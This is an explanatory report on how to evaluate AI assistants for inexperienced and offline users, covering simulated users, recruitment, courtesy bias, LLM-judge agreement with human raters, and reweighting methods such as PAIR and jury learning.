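The gap in success between the two American groups was 11 points overall and 19 points among people aged 55 and over. It remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, task difficulty, and how familiar people were with AI and how much they used it. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

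These groups are small, and only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were 55 or over. With 40 people doing four tasks each, even a perfect simulator would get a calibration error of about four or five points by chance. The difference between 11.7 and 20.3 comes from larger groups and is easier to trust than the differences between single age bands or countries.

Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated customers, who had no stated background and succeeded half the time. Speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded about 11 percentage points less often, which accounts for roughly half of their calibration error. This gap doesn't show that the simulator imitates these speakers badly, because it wasn't asked to imitate them. The simulated customers' results were closest to those of White Americans who speak Standard American English.

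The cause of the gap is unclear. Race and dialect were correlated in this sample, so the study can't separate their effects. Message length and politeness probably don't explain the gap, because they were similar in both groups. Age alone doesn't explain it either, because older speakers of Standard American English did about as well as younger ones.

The most useful comparison for Rosa would be between beginners and experienced AI users. The researchers asked participants how familiar they were with AI, but reported calibration errors only by dialect, age and country.

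### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

In *Lost in Simulation*, 39.2% of simulated customers' messages contained polite words such as "please", compared with 19.9% of real customers' messages. Simulated customers also asked questions about twice as often.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators attempted the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, whereas a real one might ask for help with "a return under Sarah". Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

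This can lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with real people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Much of what they count as customer error is ambiguity or misunderstanding. An assistant for beginners has to handle both, but a test with simulated customers would mostly draw attention to the agent's errors.

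*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) argues that assistant training causes much of the problem. Before that training, a language model can continue a conversation as many different writers would, but the training pushes it towards one consistent, cooperative voice. In the paper's comparisons, models from before the training predicted people's messages better than models from after it, and produced more varied ones. The paper suggests having the earlier version write several possible messages and an assistant model pick one without rewriting it.

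Changing the instructions is simpler but less reliable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite words sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and home city raised it for Kenyan participants by 8.6. When Zhou and colleagues tried instructions based on their own findings, some behaviours became more realistic, but the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

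### A persona that reads charts too well

To simulate Rosa, a model has to act as if it doesn't know things it does know. Panda (2026) tested this in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 take an established test of visualization literacy, the ability to read charts and graphs. The test has 53 questions about 12 kinds of chart, and its creators had published the scores of 191 people. Claude took it with personas of low, medium and high literacy, and with no persona. The low-literacy persona rarely saw charts, struggled with most of them, and sometimes picked whatever stood out.

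| Who took the test | Correct answers, with the chart as an image |
|---|---|
| Low-literacy persona | 75% |
| Medium-literacy persona | 73% |
| High-literacy persona | 75% |
| No persona | 69% |
| People, on average | About 65% |

Panda defined low literacy as a score of about 50% or less, but the low-literacy persona tied with the expert. When the model received a written description of each chart instead of an image, every version scored at least 97%.

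The model's overall pattern of answers was also closest to the human pattern when it had no persona. The low and high personas differed on other questions than those that separate weak and strong human readers.

Personas did better when the model rated the beauty of three chart designs. With each persona, the model ranked the designs in the same order as people had, although it rated all three too highly. This gives some support to Panda's view that personas can help designers compare early drafts, spot possible problems and try out test questions before recruiting people.

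Panda advises against using such personas for final evaluations meant to apply to a particular group of users, and a helpfulness score for people like Rosa would be such an evaluation. Panda also advises against using them for comparisons between cultures, for checking whether people with visual or cognitive impairments can use a system, and for systems where a misreading could cause harm, such as medical dashboards.

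These failures may come partly from the training data. Panda points out that people who can't read a bar chart rarely write about it. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025) reports that simulated older people hardly differed from middle-aged ones and rarely mentioned unfamiliar technology. It suggests this is because internet users aged roughly 18 to 45 dominate the training data.

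But heavy AI users can be hard to simulate too. *PrivacySIM* (2026) found that their privacy choices were the hardest to simulate of any group's, perhaps because these users are more cautious than models predict.

### Simulators trained on real conversations

The best case for simulated users comes from training them on what real users typed. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They used it to train one copy of a small assistant, and trained another copy with an ordinary model that was only told to act like a user.

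In the final test, 283 people on Prolific worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original assistant, and the one trained with the role-playing model won 50.6%, no better than chance. A larger role-playing model didn't help, but a larger simulator trained on real conversations did. Training with a good simulator can therefore improve an assistant for real people, at least those like WildChat's users.

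Some trained simulators are also hard to tell from people. In *TRACER* (2026), judges had to pick the real conversation from a pair, one real and one simulated. They were right over 98% of the time when the simulator was a general-purpose model, but only 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it was the trained simulator. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulator on 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, which raised its similarity to τ-bench's human customers from 73.9 to 80.2. But *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that real users' conversations still scored well above those of every simulator, including its own.

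A simulator can also make assistants perform worse without being more realistic. UserLM-8b, an early trained simulator from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), produced more varied conversations than GPT-4o did, and assistants performed worse with it. But when Zhou and colleagues tried it on τ-bench, it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, which would make the task harder for any assistant.

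### Attempts to simulate older people

No one seems to have published a simulator trained on real chats with inexperienced or older users. *Elder-Sim* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trained a model on 19,717 examples derived from a survey of ageing in China and rewritten as conversations from older people's point of view. Each simulated person also had a life history, beliefs and a personality.

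Wang and colleagues ran these characters through ten situations five times each and found that they stayed the same. With all the additions, the system's accuracy at telling its characters apart rose from 83.3% to 97.2%. Consistency matters for a simulation that has to last for weeks, but nobody compared the characters with real older people. One sample character is a retired teacher of 72 who distrusts modern technology. The simulator could portray this character consistently without showing how a real retired teacher would use a chatbot.

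Carers and clinicians can partly check whether simulated users are realistic. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026), 14 experts in dementia care rated 112 simulated responses and found them moderately to highly plausible overall. These experts have seen how people with dementia behave, which is valuable when those people can't easily take part themselves. But even someone who knows a person well may not know what that person would type when alone with a phone.

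An evaluator can also collect requests from real people. *ElderBench* (2026) drew 249 smartphone tasks across 20 Android apps from interviews with older adults and gave them to AI agents in the older adults' own words. This preserves how people ask, but a fixed request can't show what the person would do after a confusing reply.

### The circularity problem

An evaluator has to observe people like Rosa to find out whether a simulated Rosa behaves like the real one. If the study includes enough of them to check the simulator thoroughly, the evaluator could ask them about the assistant directly. If it includes none, the evaluator has no way to show that the simulator is right. Replacing a community's raters with an LLM judge raises the same difficulty.

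Better measures of realism don't remove this problem. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) has a judge compare a simulated user's typos, message lengths and number of turns with those of the real user. These are sensible criteria, but applying them requires a record of the real user's conversation, and people in the coverage gap have left none.

A small sample of people can help if its results carry over to other tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. They also advise evaluating a simulator on different human conversations from those used to improve it. Testing with simulators first would reduce the number of people an evaluator needs, but the sample still has to include people like Rosa.

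The evaluator also can't assume that the simulator makes the same error everywhere. In *Lost in Simulation*, the simulated success rate for Americans was 21 points too high on moderately difficult tasks, but on the hardest tasks it was zero when the real rate was 30.8%. An evaluator who checked only the moderately difficult tasks and then subtracted 21 points from every simulated result would make the error on the hardest tasks larger.

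The same risk arises when evaluators apply a correction from experienced users to beginners. They could investigate it by recording people who are still learning. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests AI in virtual worlds, compares simulated novices with participants' first unassisted attempts, and simulated experts with their last. Overall, its simulated users spoke about 41 times as often as the real ones, who mostly did the task in silence. A first attempt in a virtual world differs from a first attempt at using a computer, but evaluators could record first-time chatbot users in the same way.

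Until someone does, the faults a simulated Rosa finds are more useful than her successes. If she gets stuck at "upload", a person can read the conversation and see that the assistant never explained the word. If she renews her bus pass without trouble, the evaluator knows only that a language model could follow the instructions.

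## How can evaluators recruit people who are offline or do not use AI?

Evaluators can rarely recruit people who are offline or do not use AI through the websites where they find other raters. They have to send letters, knock on doors, make phone calls or work with organisations that people already know. These methods usually cost more than an online survey. They also tend to bring beginners face to face with a researcher, and beginners often praise whatever the researcher shows them.

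Very little evidence comes from people who are offline. Most of the studies below took place in India, with regular chatbot users, community health workers and rickshaw drivers, and one relied on volunteers in France.

### Where to look

| Route | Whom it can reach | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening an online panel | People who do paid surveys but have never used AI | Asking many people to find a few | Misses everyone offline |
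| Random panel that lends devices | Almost anyone with a home address | Letters, devices, internet connections and technical help | Members soon stop being beginners |
| Interviews at home | People who can't read or don't own a phone | Interviewers' time and travel | People are polite to a visitor |
| Libraries and community organisations | People who already trust the organisation | Staff time | Misses isolated people |
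| Telephone | Anyone with a basic phone | Calls, and callers or speech software | Many people ignore unknown numbers |
| Referral | People who appear on no list | Payments and time | Friends resemble each other |

The LISS panel in the Netherlands has included offline households since 2007. It draws households at random from the national population register and lends a computer and an internet connection to those without them. Ipsos's KnowledgePanel does much the same in the United States, but samples from home addresses.

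Lending Rosa a computer would bring her into the sample, but after a year of regular questionnaires she would know how to type into a box and find a menu. An evaluator who wants a beginner's judgement should therefore ask for it soon after the computer arrives. Pew Research Center's 2026 survey avoided this problem by phoning some of its panel.

Evaluators can recruit beginners at a library's computer class on the day they start, which is hard to arrange any other way. But people who come to a class want to learn, and staff may invite those they expect to cope. People may also respond differently depending on the setting, according to *Procedural Bias*, a Maricopa Community Colleges teaching text on cross-cultural research. If library visitors and telephone respondents disagree about an assistant, evaluators can't tell whether the people or the settings made the difference unless some people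 take part both ways.

Referral can reach people whom libraries and panels miss, but it could skew the estimated win rate, because one sociable volunteer could recruit many people from the same group, such as a church choir. Limiting each person to two or three invitations would help.

### How many people does an evaluator need?

Suppose an evaluator wants 400 people who have never used a chatbot. Fewer than 5% of Prolific participants fit that description, so the evaluator would have to screen at least 8,000 people there (400 / 0.05). If the share were 3%, the number would be over 13,000.

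This is cheaper than it sounds. At $15 an hour, the minimum that Zhou and colleagues paid in their studies of non-adopters, 8,000 one-minute screenings would cost about $2,000 before the website's fees, and half an hour of rating by each of the 400 would cost another $3,000. The main objection to screening an online panel is that all 400 would be people who do paid surveys on the internet.

If each person compares the same two assistants once, the margin of error for the win rate is:

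margin = 1.96 × √(w × (1 − w) / n)

Here w is the win rate and n is the number of people. With a win rate near 50% and 400 people, the margin is 4.9 percentage points. If 54% of these beginners chose the ticket-office answer, the evaluator couldn't rule out an even split.

The formula assumes that the evaluator found each person separately. People from the same library may share a teacher, a neighbourhood or an interviewer, so the twentieth person there adds less information than the first. Statisticians account for this with a design effect:

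design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their choices. A correlation of zero means people in a cluster are no more alike than strangers. With clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The 400 people then provide only as much information as 205 people recruited separately, and the margin of error grows by a factor of √1.95, to 6.8 points.

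| People | Correlation | Design effect | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 found separately | – | 1 | 4.9 points |
| 400, in 80 places with 5 each | 0.05 | 1.2 | 5.4 points |
| 400, in 20 places with 20 each | 0.05 | 1.95 | 6.8 points |
| 400, in 20 places with 20 each | 0.20 | 4.8 | 10.7 points |
| 780, in 39 places with 20 each | 0.05 | 1.95 | 4.9 points |

An interviewer who completes five sessions a day needs 80 days for 400 people, either one day in each of 80 places or four days in each of 20. Visiting 80 places gives a better estimate but requires more travel. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and it could easily be higher if a different volunteer explained the task at each library.

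Small samples are a problem in large national panels too. Pew's survey, for example, included only 189 telephone interviews. Even if the people interviewed were a simple random sample of people who prefer the phone, the margin of error for their win rate would be about seven percentage points.

### Samiksha: asking community organisations first

Community organisations can help evaluators decide what to test, as well as find people to take part. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to health chatbots in India, using a method called Samiksha. Microsoft Research India ran the project between June and August 2025 with the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI, and Karya, which offers paid data work to people with few other opportunities.

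The researchers first interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health with local communities. Four of the five had already launched chatbots. The organisations had little time, so the researchers dropped their plan to collect model answers and asked for a few hours of conversation instead.

The organisations' advice sometimes conflicted. One favoured reassuring, even slightly optimistic answers, while another wanted complete facts with references. They also reported that community health workers liked short answers, whereas patients and carers preferred longer, more comforting ones. An evaluator who recruited only health workers would miss this difference.

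Next, 15 data workers wrote 810 health questions for 10 rupees per question. Five wrote in Hindi, five in Kannada and five in Malayalam. One question was whether papaya leaves really help with dengue. Another came from someone with diabetes who didn't feel like taking tablets.

The models Sarvam-M, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 answered the questions. Then 23 native speakers, including 12 of the people who had written the questions, judged the answers. For each answer, they chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also compared answers in pairs and recorded a spoken explanation each time. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, did the same judging.

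The LLM judges gave almost everything top marks. People's scores were lower and varied much more, and people penalised missing information, small factual errors and awkward language that the LLM judges tended to overlook. The correlation between people's scores and the LLM judges' scores was only about 0.13, compared with 0.40 between the two LLM judges. The correlation with people's scores was weakest on helpfulness, at 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M.

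Every judge, human or AI, ranked Llama last. People ranked Qwen3 first, while GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first. Sarvam-M, when used as a judge, ranked Qwen3 above itself.

These low correlations don't prove that the people were right. If a judge gives nearly every answer the same score, its scores can't correlate strongly with anyone's, and disagreement among the people would lower the correlation further. Hamna and colleagues treat people's wider spread of scores as a sign of finer judgement, but some of it is probably noise. The data workers found accuracy hard to assess. Still, an evaluator who replaced these raters with GPT-4o would have picked a different winner.

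Samiksha did far less to include people without digital experience. All 15 data workers who wrote its questions used chatbots regularly, only one had stopped at high school, and the oldest was 36. These details don't cover the 11 others who joined for the rating. The question writers had more in common with Indian patients than a contractor in Ohio would, but their digital habits were more like Daniel's than Rosa's.

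The instructions also made the questions easier to answer. Coordinators encouraged writers to include enough context, although the organisations had warned that real users often leave out important details and that a good answer should start by asking for them. Each model received one message and gave one answer, so the test couldn't measure how well a model handled a conversation.

Hamna and colleagues did have some messier requests, which workers adapted from 260 questions in a real chatbot's logs into each of the three languages. These contained less detail, and many came from the middle of longer conversations, so the researchers left them out of the evaluation. That was reasonable for a test with single messages. But those questions were probably the closest in the project to what Rosa would type, and a test that allowed follow-up questions could have used more of them.

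Evaluators could adapt Samiksha for beginners by keeping its interviews with organisations and then asking those organisations for introductions to the people they serve. Those people would write and rate the questions themselves.

### compar:IA: opening the door to everyone

The French government built a website where anybody can vote on AI responses. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the site, which works much like Arena and collected more than 600,000 requests and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and 7 February 2026. About 89% of the requests were in French, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

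The designers tried to make the site easy for newcomers. It doesn't require an account, avoids technical terms, and suggests requests for people who don't know what to type. Fewer than 6% of requests used these suggestions.

Although anyone can use the site, participation is unpaid and voluntary, and Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that visitors lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools. Schools and universities use the site heavily. Science, technology and education make up about 32% of the topics, while daily life at home makes up less than 3%. Some people also hold back sensitive requests because the site may publish them.

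The site doesn't ask visitors their age, schooling or experience, so nobody can check whether retired cleaners, for example, have voted there, or give their votes extra weight. Votes from 400 beginners would be much better evidence of what beginners prefer than the site's 250,000 votes, despite a larger margin of error. That margin would be 4.9 points for the 400, compared with 0.2 for the 250,000 if those votes all concerned a single pair of models and came from a random sample.

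The project's workshops may reach Rosa more effectively than its website. More than 1,400 people have registered as potential leaders of these group sessions, where participants compare and discuss answers. A session at a library could attract people who would never seek out an AI voting site, though an evaluator should collect each person's vote before the discussion starts. Termignon and colleagues are considering an optional question about familiarity with AI, which would let an evaluator separate beginners' votes from the rest.

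### Reaching people by telephone

Websites and workshops with screens exclude people who can't read. In India, more than half of women in the poorest fifth of the population can't read at all, according to figures in *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026). Many can still use a phone. Kilkari, a service that phones Indian women with recorded messages about pregnancy and child health, has reached more than 10 million subscribers.

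FormBharo, which means "fill the form" in Hindi, is an AI system that talks with people over an ordinary phone call. Dalmia and colleagues are piloting it in rural Maharashtra with ARMMAN, one of the organisations that advised Samiksha. The system enrols low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers in a programme for care during pregnancy and after birth. The mothers don't have to read, type or install anything.

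Speech recognition first turns the caller's words into text, and a language model picks out the answers. Ordinary code then checks them, for example by making sure a phone number has ten digits, and chooses the next question. A second language model phrases the question, and a synthetic voice reads it slightly slower than normal.

Mothers and health workers tested the system and gave feedback, but the results in *FormBharo* come from simulated calls. Five women aged 18 to 35 recorded prepared answers in quiet and noisy places, near the microphone or far from it, and speaking quickly or slowly. The researchers combined the recordings into 960 calls and measured how many of the form's fields were correct at the end:

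| Model that picked out the answers | With perfect transcripts | With the speech recognition chosen for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.95% | 89.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.6% | 58.7% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of 11 models at picking out single answers from perfect transcripts, but it came tenth at completing forms from real speech. With a different speech recogniser, the typical model lost nearly 14 points. An evaluator who tests assistants only on typed text could therefore choose the wrong one for a phone service.

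Dalmia and colleagues chose Gemini 3.5 Flash, which got about one field in 13 wrong. If these errors were independent, a form with ten fields would be entirely correct less than half the time. A mother could lose the service because of a wrong phone number.

Real calls are probably harder than the recorded ones, because real callers give partial or wrong answers and correct themselves halfway through, while the recorded speakers gave complete, well-formed answers. Each recording also had only one difficulty at a time, so none combined a distant microphone with a noisy room.

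FormBharo ends the call if a caller repeatedly fails to give a valid answer to certain questions. A helpfulness test with the same rule would lose the people who were struggling most. Evaluators should include those calls in the results and have a person call back.

A person comparing two answers by telephone has to remember the first while listening to the second, so evaluators must keep the answers short, randomize their order, and offer to replay them. The ratings would also apply only to spoken answers, because a numbered list that is easy to follow on paper can be very hard to follow over the phone.

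### When people are being polite

Reaching beginners is only useful if they say what they think. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 community health workers in rural Rajasthan who tried a chatbot that played a woman with doubts about contraception, so that they could practise talking to her. Network problems affected four sessions. Of the 16 workers who finished, 14 praised how realistic the woman was or how easy the chatbot was to use.

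This apparent success may be overstated, because each worker had used the chatbot only once, with researchers in the room. Sehgal and colleagues warn of two biases. Courtesy bias is the tendency to say what will please the person asking. Novelty bias is real enthusiasm for something new, which may not last.

The workers' experience with another chatbot gives good reason for caution. Nineteen of the 20 had heard of ASHA Saheli, which answers health workers' questions on WhatsApp, but none had used it in the past month. Some cited their workload or the cost of mobile data. The workers had 7 to 21 years of experience and were not digital beginners, since they already used digital reporting tools.

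Sehgal and colleagues didn't measure how much of the praise was courtesy. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues had measured this kind of bias in an earlier experiment, *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (2012), with 450 men in Bangalore who were either rickshaw drivers or students at an elite science institute. Each man watched the same short video on two phones and said which looked better. The interviewer mentioned that one phone used her new video player.

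In the first experiment, the phones and videos were identical. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's video, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. The ratio of men who preferred the interviewer's video to those who preferred the other was about 2.5 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 when a foreign researcher interviewed rickshaw drivers through a translator.

The researchers then made one video visibly worse. These are the choices of the rickshaw drivers, with 50 men in each row:

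| What the interviewer said | Chose the worse video | Chose the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about whose player it was | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Local interviewer: the worse one is mine | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Foreign interviewer with translator: the worse one is mine | 27 | 19 | 4 |

Most drivers could see the difference, but more than half told the foreign researcher that her bad video was better. Students did this too, though less often. Ten out of 50 chose the worse video when she said it was hers, compared with one when she didn't say whose it was.

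The foreign researcher always brought a translator when interviewing the drivers, so the stronger effect may come partly from facing two people. The study also included only men and tested only video players. But a researcher who visits Rosa with a chatbot on a tablet would be in much the same position as the foreign researcher, even without saying "this one is mine".

Courtesy distorts some measurements less than others. Rosa has no reason to be more polite about one assistant than the other when she compares two unnamed ones and the researcher shows no preference. But if she has to choose between the tablet and the ticket office, she can easily guess which answer would please the researcher.

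General questions also invite flattering answers. One health worker told Sehgal and colleagues that villagers listened to her, but later described a family she had repeatedly failed to persuade. Another correctly explained in her interview why becoming pregnant again too soon is risky. But in an earlier practice call, she had twice told a woman with a nine-month-old baby that another pregnancy would do no harm. Evaluators should therefore watch what people do as well as ask them about it.

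### Changing the task for beginners

The usual rating task requires a person to read two long answers on a screen and click the one they prefer. For many people missing from rater pools, this would test their reading and computer skills as much as the quality of the answers.

Speech is often easier than reading or typing. One health worker in Rajasthan liked the chatbot's voice because she found small text on a phone hard to read. Dalmia and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment in which people completed more tasks by speaking to a phone service than by pressing its keys, whether or not they had much schooling. An interviewer can read the answers aloud and record the person's choice, as long as they use the same tone of voice for each one.

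Asking people to compare answers is also better than asking them to rate answers on a scale for most purposes. Hamna and colleagues' data workers found comparisons quicker and easier than scoring each answer. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Instrument Bias* lists unfamiliarity with rating scales and multiple-choice questions as a source of error, since practice with a format can affect the result. "Which of these could you use?" needs less practice than "How helpful was this, from one to seven?" Evaluators should let people answer "neither".

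The answers should concern something the person might do, with real local details. Rosa can judge directions to her own ticket office far better than directions to one in a city she has never visited. It also helps to include a leaflet or the office's phone number as one of the choices.

An evaluator can check whether politeness is affecting people's choices by including a plainly bad answer, such as one with no address or phone number. If many people prefer it, they may be trying to please the interviewer or may not have understood the task. The interviewer should say that another organisation made the assistants, if that is true, and that complaints are useful. Hamna and colleagues found that data workers became much more willing to criticise once they understood that nobody was evaluating them.

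After choosing an answer, Rosa should explain in her own words what she would do next. Someone who doesn't know which answer she chose can then check whether she would take her old pass and ID to the ticket office, as required. If she likes an answer but would turn up without her ID, the evaluator learns that same afternoon that her rating doesn't match how much the answer helped her.

A phone call a month later would show whether she renewed the pass, but some people won't pick up. Suppose the evaluator reaches 280 of the 400, and 168 of those reached (60%) have renewed. The true share among all 400 could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the other 120 renewed, to 72%, if all of them did. The evaluator should report this range, because people who gave up may be especially hard to reach. Asking at the start for a second phone number, such as a daughter's, would help narrow the range.

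A single session can't show whether people will keep using an assistant once the novelty wears off. For their training chatbot, Sehgal and colleagues propose a five-minute phone call each day for one or two weeks, with a small payment for each call. The same plan could work for an assistant aimed at beginners, and it would show who stops calling.

Paying participants takes more care offline than online. Sehgal and colleagues paid their participants nothing, on the advice of the partner organisation, and now recommend paying people for their time. The community organisations in Samiksha also worked for free, though Hamna and colleagues plan to pay them in future. Someone like Rosa may need cash rather than a transfer through an app, and money for her bus fare. She should get the full amount even if she criticises everything or stops early, since otherwise the payment gives her another reason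 to be agreeable.

Freely given consent is harder to get when a trusted organisation introduces the researchers. In Rajasthan, the researchers recorded a practice call before telling workers that it was part of a study, then asked for permission and offered to delete the recording. An ethics board had approved this, but Sehgal and colleagues accept that workers may have found it difficult to refuse, particularly because some seemed to think the government was assessing them. Rosa could also find it difficult to refuse if her librarian asked her to take part, so she should be able to say no without the librarian finding out.

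She also needs to know what she is agreeing to. If she has never seen a published conversation, a tick box saying that hers may be published means little. The interviewer could show her an example, explain that strangers would be able to read hers, and ask for her consent again at the end, when she knows what she has said.

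## Can reweighting or retraining make up for missing raters?

Reweighting and retraining can only partly make up for missing raters. A developer with a few inexperienced raters can give their judgements extra weight, or train the assistant to protect people like them. But both methods need real judgements, so they can't help a group that has no raters.

The evidence comes from people who labelled tweets and online comments, survey respondents in several countries, PRISM's online raters, and simulated raters. None of the studies grouped people by digital experience.

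### How weighting works

Survey researchers often have samples with too many people of one kind and too few of another. A standard remedy is post-stratification, which HUMAINE applied with census figures. Each person in a group gets the weight:

w = P / S

P is the group's share of the target population and S is its share of the sample.

Suppose 25 of an evaluator's 500 raters (5%) are inexperienced, but half of the target population is. Reweighting gives each inexperienced rater a weight of 0.50 / 0.05, or 10, and each of the other 475 a weight of 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53. Each group then counts as 250 votes.

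Reweighting corrects the result in the phone-storage example, where 70% of experienced users but 20% of inexperienced users chose the terse answer, A. It lowers A's win rate from 67.5% to 45%, which is the true rate in the target population.

Reweighting makes the result less precise. Only five of the 25 inexperienced raters chose A. If three more had done so, A's weighted win rate would have been 51%, and the evaluator would have judged A the better answer. People often change their choice when asked again, so three is a small difference.

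A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish estimates how much information remains after weighting:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 500, and their squares add up to 25 × 100 + 475 × 0.277, or about 2,632. The effective sample size is 250,000 / 2,632, or about 95. The evaluator has paid 500 people and learned roughly as much as from 95 people with equal weights. If half of the target population is inexperienced, other samples of 500 would give:

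| Inexperienced raters | Weight of each | Weight of each other rater | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 320 | 5.5 points |
| 25 | 10 | 0.53 | 95 | 10.1 points |
| 5 | 50 | 0.51 | 20 | 22 points |
| 0 | Impossible | – | – | – |

Kish's formula is a rule of thumb, and the exact margin for the 25 raters in the phone-storage example would be about eight points.

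The group in the last row has no votes, so calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero, and reweighting cannot recover its opinions. The evaluator could merge the missing group with a similar one, for example by letting occasional chatbot users stand in for people who have never used one. This makes the calculation possible, but only by assuming that the two groups agree.

### When the few don't resemble the many

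Weighting relies on a similar assumption about the 25. Someone who has never used a chatbot but takes paid surveys online can already sign up for a website and follow written instructions, which Rosa can't do.

Suppose these 25 people chose A half the time, while inexperienced people in general would choose it 20% of the time. A's weighted win rate would be 60%, but the true figure would be 45%. Recruiting more people from the same website wouldn't correct the error.

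Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, point out that weighting reduces bias only when the traits behind the weights are related to people's judgements. Weighting by age to match the census won't help much if Rosa differs from the raters mainly in digital experience. The evaluator also needs to know how common each trait is in the population. A census can supply this for age, and Pew's survey can supply it for chatbot use among American adults. Raters must also describe themselves accurately, but people who want a place in a paid study of beginners have a reason to claim they are beginners.

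### PAIR: copying the judgements of rare raters

Eckman and colleagues tested whether weighting helps when the judgements are used to train a model. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), converts the weights into whole numbers and copies each judgement that many times.

They started with 3,000 English tweets that real people had labelled as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not. They then invented a population that was half lenient and half strict. If 40% of the real labels called a tweet offensive, a lenient person might have a 30% chance of doing so and a strict person a 50% chance. The researchers varied this shift from 5 to 30 percentage points, and drew simulated labels for four training sets:

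| Training set | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

In the unbalanced set, lenient people supply two-thirds of the labels but make up half the population, so their labels get a weight of 0.75 and strict people's labels get 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, which is why PAIR uses each strict label twice.

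The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, as a classifier on each set. They measured calibration, meaning how closely the model's predicted probability matched the share of people who called a tweet offensive. They also measured F1, a score for yes-or-no decisions that balances false alarms against misses.

For offensive language, the models trained on unbalanced sets were worse calibrated, and increasingly so as the two types of people differed more. The PAIR model was calibrated about as well as the one trained on representative labels. F1 hardly differed across the four training sets, because a model that predicts 70% when it should predict 80% still gives the correct label.

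For hate speech, PAIR brought no clear gain overall. Only 16.7% of the labels were positive, and for moderate shifts the representative set gave worse calibration than the other three. But on divisive tweets, which 40% to 60% of people had labelled as hateful, the PAIR model did about as well as the representative one and better than the unbalanced ones.

This is encouraging, but the simulation was an easy case for PAIR because the strict people in the training set had exactly the same tendencies as the strict people left out. Eckman and colleagues also tested only classifiers that answer yes or no about a text. They did not train a reward model or ask which of two answers was more helpful.

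A developer could apply the same weights when training a reward model by multiplying the penalty for each record by the rater's weight. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives some reason to expect this to work. It weights preference data from varied sources to train specialised reward models and reports success on real human preferences. A developer would still need a collection of beginners' choices to aim such a method at beginners.

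The F1 result shows a risk in testing reward models by counting correct choices. Suppose 55% of the population prefers A, and a reward model trained on unbalanced data predicts 70%. The model still picks the right answer, so its accuracy doesn't fall. But with the weaker penalty from the phone-storage example (β = 0.2), the assistant would write A 99% of the time, compared with 73% if the prediction had been right.

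### Jury learning: choosing whose judgements count

Weighting by population share gives everyone in the population equal say. A developer may want to give some people more say, for example because they bear most of the harm from a bad answer.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a way to do this for toxic comments. Their dataset had 107,620 social media comments, each scored from 0 to 4 for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. They trained a model to predict every individual rater's scores, using the comment, the rater's recorded traits and the rater's ID number. The training objective was to minimise the average of:

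(predicted score − actual score)²

After this training, the developer decides whose judgements count by setting the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance six women and six men. To judge a new comment, the system draws matching raters at random, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median of the averages. In the phone-storage example, a jury of six experienced and six inexperienced raters would on average give A 45% of its votes, whatever the mix in the rater pool.

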